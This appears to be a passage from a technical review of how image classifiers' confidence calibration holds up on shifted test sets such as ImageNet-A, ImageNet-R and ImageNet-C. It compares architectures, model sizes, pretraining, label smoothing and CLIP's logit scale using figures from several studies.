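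Hendrycks and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of three convolutional designs, all trained on ImageNet alone. The larger versions had higher accuracy, lower calibration error and higher AURRA on ImageNet-A. Adding Squeeze-and-Excitation to a ResNeXt-101 helped even more. Squeeze-and-Excitation summarises each feature over the whole image and uses the summary to strengthen or weaken that feature. Hendrycks and colleagues call this self-attention, but it doesn't compare patches as a transformer does. Adding it raised accuracy by less than one point on ordinary images of the same classes but by about ten points on ImageNet-A, where it also greatly improved calibration.

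The larger networks were better calibrated, the reverse of the 2017 pattern. But they still got most of ImageNet-A wrong, and the paper shows the calibration errors only in graphs. A gain of several points in accuracy can lower the calibration error by the same amount without any change in confidence.

*Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) gives exact figures for five much more accurate models. Four are ResNeXts pretrained on Instagram images, and the fifth was trained only on ImageNet. The fifth has the same architecture as the smallest Instagram model, so any difference between those two comes from the training. All figures are percentages on ImageNet-A.

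| ResNeXt-101 version | Pretraining | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | AURRA | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×8d | none | 10.2 | 54.5 | 12.3 | 64.7 |
| 32×8d | Instagram | 45.4 | 26.8 | 66.3 | 72.2 |
| 32×16d | Instagram | 53.1 | 22.8 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| 32×32d | Instagram | 58.1 | 19.0 | 80.2 | 77.1 |
| 32×48d | Instagram | 61.0 | 17.6 | 82.4 | 78.6 |

Pretraining halved the calibration error of the 32×8d model, and the larger models had even lower errors. The last column, the sum of accuracy and calibration error, is an upper limit on average confidence, because the RMS error, like the ECE, is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If each model was overconfident by a similar amount at every level of confidence, its average confidence was close to this limit. Average confidence would then have risen from about 65% to about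 79% while accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, and the calibration error would have fallen because accuracy rose more than confidence. If average confidence had stayed at 65%, the gap for the largest model would have been only 4 points.

Higher accuracy explains only part of the gain in AURRA. A model with accuracy a would have an AURRA of a if its confidence were uninformative, and a(1 − ln a) if every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one. For the model trained only on ImageNet, these values are 10.2% and 33.5%. Its actual AURRA was 12.3%, which is 9% of the way from the first value to the second. The smallest Instagram model got 58% of the way and the largest 71%, so their confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ImageNet-only model, because the ResNet-50 filter probably also removed many images that a ResNeXt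 trained on the same data would have classified correctly and confidently.

### Seven families compared

Orhan's five models all have closely related convolutional designs. In 2021, researchers at Google published a much wider comparison, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Their full collection of results covers 180 models from 16 families, and the main analysis uses these seven:

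| Family | Architecture | Pretraining | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | convolutional | none | 62 |
| SimCLR | convolutional (ResNet) | images without labels | 26–384 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | convolutional (ResNeXt) | Instagram images with hashtags | 88–829 |
| BiT | convolutional (ResNet) | large labelled collections | 26–937 |
| ViT | transformer | large labelled collections | 87–633 |
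| MLP-Mixer | neither | large labelled collections | 60–590 |
| CLIP | ResNet or transformer | images with text | 26 and 88 |

MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but passes information between them through fully connected layers instead of self-attention. Every model except CLIP had its final training on ImageNet. CLIP classified the images zero-shot.

The team tested the models on ordinary ImageNet images and four shifted collections. ImageNet-C consists of ordinary validation images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and compression, at five levels of severity. The other three, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, contain natural images. ImageNetV2 is the mildest shift and has 10,000 new photographs, gathered by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. The study didn't test ObjectNet.

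For each model, the researchers calculated the ECE with 100 bins of equal size, once with the original confidence and once after temperature scaling. They fitted the temperature on 10,000 ordinary validation images and kept the other 40,000 for testing. They used the same temperature for the shifted sets, so the scaled results show what happens when a user corrects a model on familiar images and then uses it on an unfamiliar kind. Scaling also makes the model families easier to compare, because a model that is too confident everywhere can have a high ECE that hides how it otherwise compares with other models.

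On ordinary images, MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks Guo and colleagues measured in 2017. BiT is a ResNet, so its good calibration seemed to conflict with the 2017 figures for ResNets. After temperature scaling, the two sets of results agreed.

The old size effect also appeared on these images, but it was weaker. Within most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE after scaling. For example, one ViT model had a classification error of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%, while a larger one had 11.8% and 1.7%. ResNeXt-WSL was the exception, since its larger models had both lower classification error and lower ECE.

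### Larger models kept their calibration better

The effect of model size reversed under distribution shift, so a large model could be slightly worse calibrated than a small one on clean photographs but better calibrated on badly blurred ones. As the corruptions in ImageNet-C grew more severe, classification error and ECE generally rose, but more slowly for larger models. At high severity, the larger models in most families had lower ECE, especially after temperature scaling.

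Calibration also declined more slowly for MLP-Mixer and ViT than for the other families, with or without scaling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* argues that for some recent families, calibration declines so slowly that the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice.

The evidence on size comes mainly from ImageNet-C, where the researchers could increase the shift in steps. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, they found that the families compared much as they did on ordinary ImageNet. They also found that accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated, both within families and across test sets. The paper plots the results for these three sets without a table of values, so the order of the models is clearer than the size of the differences.

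Models that were Pareto-optimal for accuracy and calibration on ordinary images remained so on the shifted sets. A user who picks one of these models is therefore unlikely to find another in the study that beats it on both measures on the hard sets. Its confidence may still be unreliable there, because the most accurate model in any comparison is always Pareto-optimal, however poor its calibration. Suppose model P has an accuracy of 90% and an ECE of 6%, model Q has 85% and 3%, and model R has 80% and 4%. R isn't Pareto-optimal, because Q beats it on both measures. P and Q both are, although P has the worst calibration of the three.

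This is still more encouraging than what Ovadia and colleagues found. The two results don't contradict each other, because Ovadia's team compared methods for correcting confidence and the Google team compared model families. A correction fitted to ordinary images may stop working on shifted ones even if the better model remains better.

The Google team also asked whether a user benefits more from a more accurate model or a better-calibrated one. In their scenario, the user can accept a model's answer and incur a penalty if it is wrong, or abstain for a fixed penalty when confidence is low. They compared a large BiT model with a small one that had about 8 points more classification error but an ECE 0.9 points lower. On ordinary images, the large model incurred a lower penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%. The more accurate model also did better in most settings when they tested several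 pairs of models on ImageNet-R. But the scenario fixes the share of images on which the user abstains, so the penalty depends mainly on how the model ranks images by confidence. A model that is overconfident by 20 points on every image would do as well as a calibrated one. The result is therefore a good reason to prefer accuracy when the user can set the abstention rate, but a weaker one when the user relies on a fixed threshold, such as 90% confidence.

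### A power law for calibration error

For some families, the relationship between classification error and ECE was regular enough for the researchers to describe it with a formula:

y = a·xᵏ

Here x is the classification error, y is the ECE, and a and k are constants fitted separately for each model family. The researchers plotted one point for each combination of model and test set. The formula fitted ResNeXt-WSL particularly well.

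The exponent k determines how fast the ECE falls as a family's models become more accurate. If k is 1, the ECE is always the same fraction of the classification error. If k is 1.5, cutting the classification error to a quarter cuts the ECE to an eighth. With invented values of a = 0.3 and k = 1.5, a model that gets 60% of a test set wrong would have an ECE of about 14%, and one that gets 15% wrong would have about 1.7%.

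The constant a is the average confidence that the curve predicts for images the model always gets wrong. When x is 1, every answer is wrong, so the ECE equals average confidence, and the formula gives y = a. A lower value is better, and a difference in a between families would not be a side effect of accuracy.

The formula summarises the measurements but doesn't explain them, and it can't hold everywhere. It predicts an ECE near zero for any model that is almost always right, but a model with 99% accuracy and 80% average confidence has an ECE of at least 19%. Some of the fits also use few points. Apart from ImageNet-C, there were four test sets, which gives 16 points for the four ResNeXt-WSL models and only eight for the two CLIP models.

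### How much of the link follows from accuracy alone?

Accuracy and calibration can be strongly correlated even if no model's confidence responds to the difficulty of the images. If every model had an average confidence of 75% on ImageNet-A, the ECE would be at least 70% for a model with 5% accuracy, but could be as low as 5% for a model with 70% accuracy.

Using 100 bins may also exaggerate the trend. Each bin holds only 75 ImageNet-A images, and the resulting bias makes the improvement from 50% to 90% accuracy look larger than it is. Below 50% accuracy, the bias makes any improvement look smaller than it is.

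A better test is whether a model's confidence goes down when its accuracy does. The ImageNet-C results suggest that it does. In the three best families, the ECE changed much less than the classification error as the damage became more severe, which would have been impossible if confidence had stayed the same. Let the subscript 0 stand for clean images and 1 for damaged ones. Average confidence on the clean images is at least acc₀ − ECE₀, and on the damaged images it is at most acc₁ + ECE₁. Therefore

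fall in confidence ≥ (acc₀ − acc₁) − ECE₀ − ECE₁

If accuracy drops from 85% to 60% while the ECE rises from 2% to 6%, average confidence must have dropped by at least 17 points. If confidence had not changed, the ECE on the damaged images would have been at least 23%. So these models did become less confident as images got harder, at least when the damage was artificial. No such step-by-step series exists for the natural test sets, each of which differs from ordinary ImageNet in its own way.

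Another test is to compare model families at the same accuracy. Accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be, so matching it gives the models the same limit, and it also cancels most of the bias from binning. On ordinary images, the Google team found that ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models of equal accuracy. In another close comparison, one of the larger ResNeXt-WSL models had 3 points less classification error than ViT-B/32, but its ECE was about 3 points higher.

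Differences between families on the shifted sets also remained in the regressions on negative log-likelihood and Brier score, and the largest MLP-Mixer and ViT models stayed Pareto-optimal on these measures in most cases. ImageNet-A is the weakest evidence because its ResNet-50 filter probably puts other convolutional networks at a disadvantage. The pattern was similar on ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2, which have no such filter.

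*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) later found the same ranking with a new calibration measure, based on how the true labels are distributed for a given set of predicted probabilities. The measure depends less than older ones on which probabilities a model produces most often. The test used 1,000 ImageNet validation images, with brightness changed in 10% steps from 50% darker to 50% brighter. On the new measure, a ViT was better calibrated than a ResNet at every step, and both models' scores barely changed. On a related measure without that reduced dependence, the better-calibrated model varied with brightness. The result supports the family difference, but it comes from two models and a mild shift.

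Higher accuracy therefore explains part of the improvement, and probably most of it for models that started near zero on ImageNet-A. It doesn't explain the differences between model families, which may come from architecture, training or both. The Google team found that the amount of pretraining data alone couldn't explain them.

### Larger models since 2021

*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested vision transformers with about 22 million, 87 million and 325 million parameters. The Plex models add two components to a standard pretrained transformer. One combines the predictions of several versions of the network that share most of their weights, and the other accounts for some images being harder to label than others. Some of the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and others on up to four billion images from JFT.

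Their average ECE on shifted data fell as model size increased, and it was lower for models trained on JFT than for those trained on ImageNet-21K. Plex lowered the average by roughly 3%, which probably means percentage points, compared with the same transformer without the additions. These findings fit the 2021 results, but only two of the six datasets in the average, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, are hard sets of interest here, so a lower average doesn't guarantee a lower ECE on either. The others are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C and two sets of ordinary test images with new labels that record how far people disagreed, so those two involve no change in the pictures. The researchers also used ObjectNet in other tests but left it out of this average.

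One result from the same work seems to conflict with the correlation found in 2021. Tran and colleagues found that a model's pretraining loss predicted its later performance on most tasks, but not its calibration error. They considered this plausible, since a model can be well calibrated without being accurate. The results may differ because the studies covered different ranges of models and images. The 2021 Google study compared models from AlexNet to large transformers, on images from clean to badly damaged, and over so wide a range ECE varies with accuracy. Tran's team compared closely related transformers and averaged over many datasets, including ordinary ones on which the errors were already small. In such a comparison, the method used to produce the confidence can matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

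*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) introduced ViT-22B and compared it on ImageNet-C with a standard ViT-L and with Plex.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Negative log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 | 70.1% | 1.28 | 0.05 |
| Plex-L/32 | 71.3% | 1.21 | 0.02 |
| ViT-22B | 83.7% | 0.63 | 0.01 |

Plex-L is only 1.2 points more accurate than ViT-L, but its ECE is less than half as high. ViT-22B is more than 12 points more accurate than Plex-L, and its ECE is about one point lower. ViT-22B also has a better combination of accuracy and ECE on ordinary ImageNet than the models from the 2021 study, with or without temperature scaling. It is many times larger than any model in that study but at least as well calibrated, which the 2017 findings would not have suggested. But the researchers measured calibration only on ordinary and artificially damaged images,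 and reported only accuracy for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

Hekler and colleagues returned to ImageNet-A in 2025. The older models in their comparison had a much higher ECE there than on ordinary images, while current models had about the same ECE on both. On ImageNetV2, the older models again had a higher ECE than on ordinary images, but current models had a substantially lower one.

This is the most direct evidence that newer models hold up on natural adversarial examples, but ECE can stay the same while a model goes from underconfident to overconfident. Several of these models are underconfident on ordinary images, which would explain why a mild shift such as ImageNetV2 lowered their ECE. A model that is underconfident by 6 points on ordinary images and overconfident by 6 points on ImageNet-A could have an ECE of 6% on both. The change would matter to users, because underconfidence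 leads to needless checks and overconfidence to missed mistakes.

None of these comparisons reports a calibration error on ObjectNet, which is a serious gap because ObjectNet is less likely than the other two hard sets to overlap with the training data. The 2021, 2022 and 2023 studies came too early to include SigLIP 2, the Perception Encoder or DINOv3, and DINOv3 is also newer than the comparison by Hekler and colleagues. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports ECE on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, but for versions of CLIP with further training.

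Where a calibration error is missing, accuracy still gives the upper limit on average overconfidence, shown here in percentage points.

| Model | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B, fine-tuned | 12.1 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| DINOv3, linear layer | 13.1 | 8.9 | 21.0 |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 9.5 | 3.4 | 12.0 |
| Perception Encoder, zero-shot | 7.4 | 3.5 | 11.8 |

On ImageNet-R, overconfidence would be modest even in the worst case. The potential for overconfidence is greatest on ObjectNet, where ViT-22B could be overconfident on up to a quarter of its answers. Detecting any underconfidence would require measuring calibration directly.

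## Does architecture or training explain the differences?

Training seems to explain more than architecture, at least for networks designed since about 2020. Google's 2021 paper *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* came close to the opposite conclusion, naming architecture as a major determinant of calibration. But the convolutional networks it studied were older designs, and its pretraining experiments used only ordinary ImageNet images. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, later studies found small differences in calibration between modern convolutional networks and transformers, and much larger differences between kinds of training. None of these later studies measured calibration on ObjectNet.

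### The case for architecture

The best-calibrated families in the 2021 study were MLP-Mixer and ViT, neither of which is convolutional. The Google team suspected that spatial inductive bias, meaning the assumptions about images built into an architecture, played a part. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture.

The team first checked whether size or pretraining could explain the gap. Size couldn't explain it, because no size of BiT matched the combination of accuracy and ECE that ViT models reached. To test pretraining, the team compared BiT models that were pretrained on three datasets of very different sizes and then fine-tuned in the same way on ImageNet. R50x1 has 50 layers of standard width, and R101x3 has 101 layers, each three times as wide.

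| Pretraining data | Images | ECE of R50x1 | ECE of R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21K | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

These values are for ordinary ImageNet images after temperature scaling. More data made the models more accurate, but the smaller model's ECE hardly changed and the larger model's followed no clear trend.

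The three versions also differed in how long pretraining lasted, so the team trained more BiT models to separate the effect of duration from that of dataset size. The number of images had no significant effect on ECE when the number of training steps was fixed, but longer pretraining on the same images raised both accuracy and ECE. In one pair of R101x3 models, longer training lowered classification error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

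This is good evidence that the amount of pretraining doesn't explain why ViT was better calibrated than BiT on ordinary images, but other aspects of training still could. The kind of pretraining seems to affect calibration. SimCLR and BiT are both ResNets, yet SimCLR had a higher ECE at a given accuracy, even compared with BiT models pretrained on ImageNet alone. The main difference is that SimCLR's pretraining used no labels. ResNeXt-WSL, which learned from unreliable hashtags, also did worse than ResNets trained on proper labels.

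### Two architectures, two kinds of training

Vishniakov and colleagues separated the two factors more directly by comparing supervised and CLIP versions of a convolutional design, ConvNeXt, and a transformer, ViT-B/16. ConvNeXt dates from 2022 and has much in common with transformers, including its training recipe. All four image networks have between 87 and 89 million parameters.

The supervised models were trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet. The CLIP models were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs, and classified the test images zero-shot. ImageNet accuracy was nearly equal among the supervised models and among the CLIP models, but it differed more between the two groups.

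| Model | Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | ECE on ImageNet | ECE on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | supervised | 85.5% | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| ViT-B/16 | supervised | 85.5% | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CLIP | 66.3% | 0.085 | 0.141 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 67.0% | 0.073 | 0.133 |

Supervised ConvNeXt had a lower ECE than supervised ViT, by 1.8 points on ImageNet and 1.3 points on ImageNet-R. Vishniakov's team called ConvNeXt better on ImageNet and competitive on ImageNet-R. Among the CLIP models, ViT had a slightly lower ECE on both datasets. Training made a much bigger difference than architecture. On ImageNet-R, the CLIP models had higher ECE than their supervised counterparts, by 11.3 points for ConvNeXt and 9.2 points for ViT.

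The reliability diagrams show that both CLIP models were overconfident on both test sets, with many predictions close to 100% confidence. The supervised models were slightly underconfident on ImageNet-R. Accuracy can't explain this difference, because the CLIP models were more accurate on ImageNet-R and so had less room for overconfidence. Vishniakov and colleagues concluded that training data and the training objective could influence calibration more than architecture does.

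They also tested other sizes. The table gives the ECE in per cent, first on ImageNet and then on ImageNet-R.

| Model | Small | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, supervised | 2.2 / 3.5 | 2.9 / 2.2 | 3.1 / 2.3 |
| ViT, supervised | 3.4 / 5.6 | 4.7 / 3.7 | 4.1 / 3.7 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | – | 1.7 / 8.0 | 1.9 / 9.0 |
| ViT, CLIP | – | 3.0 / 9.4 | 3.1 / 9.8 |

ConvNeXt had the lower ECE in every pair here, so the base-size CLIP models were the only exceptions. The supervised ConvNeXts also showed the effect of size that the Google team found. ECE rose from 2.1% for the smallest model, ConvNeXt-Tiny, to 3.1% for the largest on ordinary images, but fell from 7.3% to 2.3% on ImageNet-R.

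The comparison between supervised and CLIP training is less uniform. On ordinary images, the large and huge CLIP models had a lower ECE than supervised models of the same design and size. These CLIP models were trained on a larger dataset, LAION-2B, than the smaller CLIP models, so model size and training data changed together. On ImageNet-R, the CLIP models had a higher ECE than the supervised models at every size.

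Each of the four main cells has only one trained network, so a gap of about one point could come from the particular training run. The supervised and CLIP models also differ in their training images, their objective, whether they had any final training on the 1,000 classes, and how they turn scores into probabilities. The experiment can't show which of these differences made the CLIP models overconfident. The comparison of architectures is also affected by training, because the supervised ViT came from DeiT 3, which used its own training recipe. The team measured calibration on only one of the three hard sets, ImageNet-R.

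### Why the two studies disagree

Vishniakov and colleagues point out that the convolutional networks in the Google study were older designs such as ResNets. They also suggest that the results on CLIP differ because the two teams tested different versions of it. The Google team used OpenAI's original models and found them well calibrated for their accuracy, whereas Vishniakov's team used models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains on other data.

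Temperature scaling may be a third reason. The Google team bases its case for architecture largely on ECE after scaling, while Vishniakov's team reports figures for the unscaled confidence, which still includes any general over- or underconfidence.

*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) provides a check on the explanation about older designs. It compares BiT and ConvNeXt with two kinds of transformer, ViT and Swin. Swin applies self-attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer. All the models in the main comparison were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table shows results for one large model from each family, in per cent.

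| Model | ECE on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | ECE on ImageNet-R | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | ECE on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x4 | 6.3 | 54.1 | 11.5 | 58.5 | 12.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.3 | 64.6 | 3.0 | 58.2 | 7.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.7 | 61.8 | 2.9 | 46.4 | 12.6 |
| Swin-L | 5.7 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 59.0 | 6.8 |

On both hard sets, ConvNeXt-L's calibration is much closer to Swin-L's than to BiT's, although ConvNeXt and BiT are both convolutional, so whether a network uses convolutions is a poor guide to its calibration. Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner between convolutional networks and transformers, and warned against crediting self-attention whenever a transformer does well. They suggested that design details borrowed from transformers, such as activation and normalization choices, might explain ConvNeXt's results, but they did not test this.

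Older ResNets still seem to be somewhat worse calibrated than newer architectures of similar accuracy. On ImageNet-R, BiT-R101x1 had an accuracy of 43.7% and an ECE of 7.5%, while ViT-B/16 had 43.1% and 5.3%. On ImageNet-A, BiT-R152x2 and ConvNeXt-B both had an accuracy of about 53%, with ECEs of 10.4% and 8.3% respectively. These gaps of about two points fit the Google team's finding, but they are far smaller than the gaps between supervised and CLIP models on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-A was filtered using a ResNet-50, which may have widened the gap on that dataset.

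Even image preparation can matter more than the architecture. The table uses the settings that timm, a library of pretrained image models, recommends for each network. In their main experiments, Pinto and colleagues instead resized every image to 256 pixels and cropped it to the central 224. With that preparation, ECE on ImageNet-A was 29.9% for BiT-R152x4 and 12.0% for ViT-L/16. With the recommended settings, BiT's accuracy nearly doubled and the two models were about level. Fine-tuning ViT-L/16 on larger images also cut its ECE on ImageNet-A from 12.6% to 6.1%.

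Comparing the two studies suggests that ViT's training recipe matters too. On ordinary images, Pinto and colleagues measured an ECE of 1.4% for ViT-B/16, while Vishniakov's team measured 4.3% for the DeiT 3 version. Both versions have the same basic architecture and were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the recipes produced networks with different accuracies, 77.9% and 85.5% respectively. The studies' figures for ConvNeXt-B agree to within half a point, so a difference in measurement is unlikely to explain the gap in ECE. ConvNeXt can therefore be better or worse calibrated than ViT on ordinary images, depending on the ViT version.

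Which architecture appears best calibrated can also depend on the measure. In a comparison by Hekler and colleagues on artificially damaged images, ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE, but the ECE of BEiT, a vision transformer, rose less from its starting value. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* can't settle the question, because it again compared a ViT with a ResNet.

### Pretraining matters more on the hard sets

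Pinto and colleagues also tested three networks trained on ImageNet alone. Comparing them with their pretrained versions keeps the architecture fixed and shows the effect of pretraining on two of the hard sets. All figures are percentages.

| Model | ImageNet-21K pretraining | ECE on ImageNet | ECE on ImageNet-R | ECE on ImageNet-A | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | no | 3.3 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
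| ConvNeXt-B | yes | 2.9 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 52.6 |
| Swin-B | no | 5.1 | 8.7 | 20.4 | 34.4 |
| Swin-B | yes | 8.5 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 49.9 |

On ImageNet-A, pretraining lowered the ECE by 14.3 points for ConvNeXt-B, 13.9 points for ConvNeXt-L, and 11.9 points for Swin-B. The two architectures differed by only about two points without pretraining and hardly at all with it.

On ordinary images, pretraining barely changed ConvNeXt-B's ECE and raised Swin-B's. An experiment on ordinary images alone would not have shown the benefit, so the BiT results can't be assumed to hold for ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. Swin-B may have become underconfident on ordinary images, which would explain why its ECE rose there and fell on ImageNet-R.

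On ImageNet-A, much of the benefit of pretraining came from higher accuracy. ConvNeXt-B's average confidence could be no higher than its accuracy plus its ECE, which was 58.3% without pretraining and 60.9% with it. If its actual confidence was close to this limit, pretraining made the network much more accurate without lowering its average confidence.

### Larger comparisons of pretrained models

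Three broader studies varied the pretrained model, but none of them measured calibration on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ObjectNet.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) collected 326 public models and compared matched groups on ordinary ImageNet images. To compare convolutional networks with transformers, they used equal numbers of each, with nearly equal parameter counts, and left out convolutional designs from before 2020. Their calibration measure is the geometric mean of the ECE and the adaptive calibration error, which compares probability and accuracy for each class separately. Most of the 1,000 class probabilities are close to zero, so the adaptive error is tiny. For example, an ECE of 0.04 and an adaptive error of 0.0005 combine to about 0.0045.

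| First group | Second group | Error, first group | Error, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ImageNet only | Convolutional, ImageNet-21K | 0.0048 | 0.0026 |
| Transformers, ImageNet only | Transformers, ImageNet-21K | 0.0046 | 0.0027 |
| Convolutional | Transformers | 0.0048 | 0.0046 |
| Standard models | Image-text models | 0.0044 | 0.0337 |

The difference between convolutional networks and transformers was not statistically significant, and the other three were. Architecture again mattered less than training.

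The benefit of ImageNet-21K seems to conflict with the BiT experiments, which also used ordinary images. This may be because Hesse's team measured the original confidence, whereas the BiT figures were measured after temperature scaling. If more data mainly corrects average over- or underconfidence, scaling would hide the improvement. Public models trained on different data may also have different training recipes. The Google team avoided this problem by training its own BiT models for the closer tests.

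In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained models and tested them under distribution shift. One of their datasets, PACS, has seven classes of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They tested on art after training on the other three styles, a shift similar to that of ImageNet-R. ECE fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also tended to be lower when the same architecture was pretrained on a larger dataset.

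Architecture still made some difference there. VGG and MLP-Mixer didn't follow the general trend towards better accuracy and calibration in larger models, although MLP-Mixer had been one of the best families in the Google study.

The third study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), covers 420 models trained on eight tasks, ranging from wildlife photographs to mammograms. Some models started from random weights and used one of six architectures, including ResNets, a ConvNeXt and a ViT. Others started from large pretrained models such as CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. The pretrained models were consistently better calibrated, with and without distribution shift, whichever method the team used to correct confidence. The two groups contained different mixtures of architectures, so the comparison is less strict than the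 one between versions of the same ConvNeXt, but the result held across very different kinds of image.

### The training loss and when to stop

Pretraining is only one part of training. Another is label smoothing, which tells a network during training to be slightly unsure of the right answer. With C classes and a smoothing strength of λ, the target probability of the true class drops from 1 to

1 − λ + λ/C

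and each of the other classes gets λ/C. With 1,000 classes and λ = 0.1, the true class has a target of 0.9001. A network that learns these targets gives less confident answers.

The Google team tested this by training EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE on ImageNet-C, but the best amount depended on how badly damaged the images were. Smoothing had mostly lowered the network's confidence, and after scaling, the network trained without it had the lowest ECE at every level of damage. ResNets behaved similarly.

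In any comparison of architectures that uses uncorrected confidence, a difference in label smoothing between two training recipes can therefore look like a difference between architectures. Roschewitz and colleagues likewise found that the choice of loss mattered less after correction. Without correction, the best results under distribution shift came from combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation, a loss term that penalises very confident predictions. Neither was needed once they corrected confidence after training.

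The point at which training stops may also matter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a paper mainly about language models, uses this stopping point to explain why the image classifiers of 2017 and 2021 gave such different results. Developers of classifiers usually watch accuracy on held-out images and often keep training after the loss on those images has started to rise. Rising loss with steady or improving accuracy is a typical sign of growing overconfidence. Developers of language models tend to stop before the held-out loss rises, which leaves less miscalibration to correct.

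Training length alone does not reliably predict calibration. Longer pretraining raised the ECE of BiT models, but Hesse and colleagues found that, among three related recipes for training on ImageNet, the two longer ones had lower calibration error than the shortest. The error was 0.0048 after 100 passes through the data, 0.0026 after 300 and 0.0030 after 600. The stopping explanation applies only to images like the held-out ones, so a network whose training stops at the lowest loss on ordinary photographs can still be badly overconfident on ImageNet-A.

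## Are zero-shot image-text models better calibrated than supervised ones?

Only some zero-shot models are better calibrated than supervised ones, at least before recalibration. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the best-known CLIP transformer has about the same calibration error as good supervised networks of similar size, but models of the same design trained on other data can have much higher error. Calibration also varies by test set, and one of OpenAI's original models has an ECE of about 2% on ImageNet-R and 21% on ImageNet-A. Most of the measurements date from 2023 and 2024, and several later papers still test CLIP models from 2021.

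### From similarities to probabilities

CLIP compares a picture's vector v with the vector tₖ of each class prompt. It multiplies each cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, by a scale s and applies the softmax over all the class prompts:

pₖ = exp(s × cos(v, tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(s × cos(v, tⱼ))

*C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) writes the same formula with a temperature of 0.01, which is 1/s. *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) gives the scale directly as 100.

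Suppose that, with two classes, a picture has a similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a candle" and 0.25 to "a photo of a lantern". At a scale of 100, the logits are 27 and 25, and the confidence in "candle" is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. At a scale of 1, the model still predicts "candle", but the logits differ by only 0.02 and the confidence is about 50.5%.

With a scale of 1 and 200 classes, no image could get a confidence above 3.6%, because the similarities can't differ by more than 2. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show the effect on real data in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. When they put CLIP's raw similarities through a softmax, the probabilities were nearly uniform, and even correct answers had only slightly more probability than the other classes. They call this systematic underconfidence. This result applies to CLIP without its scale, so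 it doesn't conflict with findings that CLIP in normal use is overconfident on some test sets.

### From captions to class names

CLIP learns its scale during training, on a different task from the one it performs at test time. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard training loss. For each image in a batch, a softmax runs over all the captions in the batch, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the caption that belongs to the image. The loss also includes the same term for each caption, with the softmax over all the images. Training adjusts the scale along with the rest of the network, which pushes the scale towards the value that gives the best probabilities for matching captions to images.

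During training, the model matches each image to a caption in a batch that may hold tens of thousands of them, most describing unrelated pictures. A zero-shot classifier chooses from a much shorter list of classes, but some can be very similar, such as two breeds of terrier. Its prompts also name only the object, without the details that can distinguish a caption's picture from others. A logit scale that suits caption matching can therefore be too high or too low for classification.

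The length of the class list also affects confidence. If the best class leads every other class by 0.02 at a scale of 100, its confidence is 88% with two classes, 3.6% with 200 and 0.7% with 1,000. With 200 classes, a confidence of 88% would require a lead of 0.073 over all the others. The effect is much smaller on a real list, where most classes are far behind the best one. A longer list usually lowers accuracy too, and calibration changes only if confidence and accuracy fall by different amounts.

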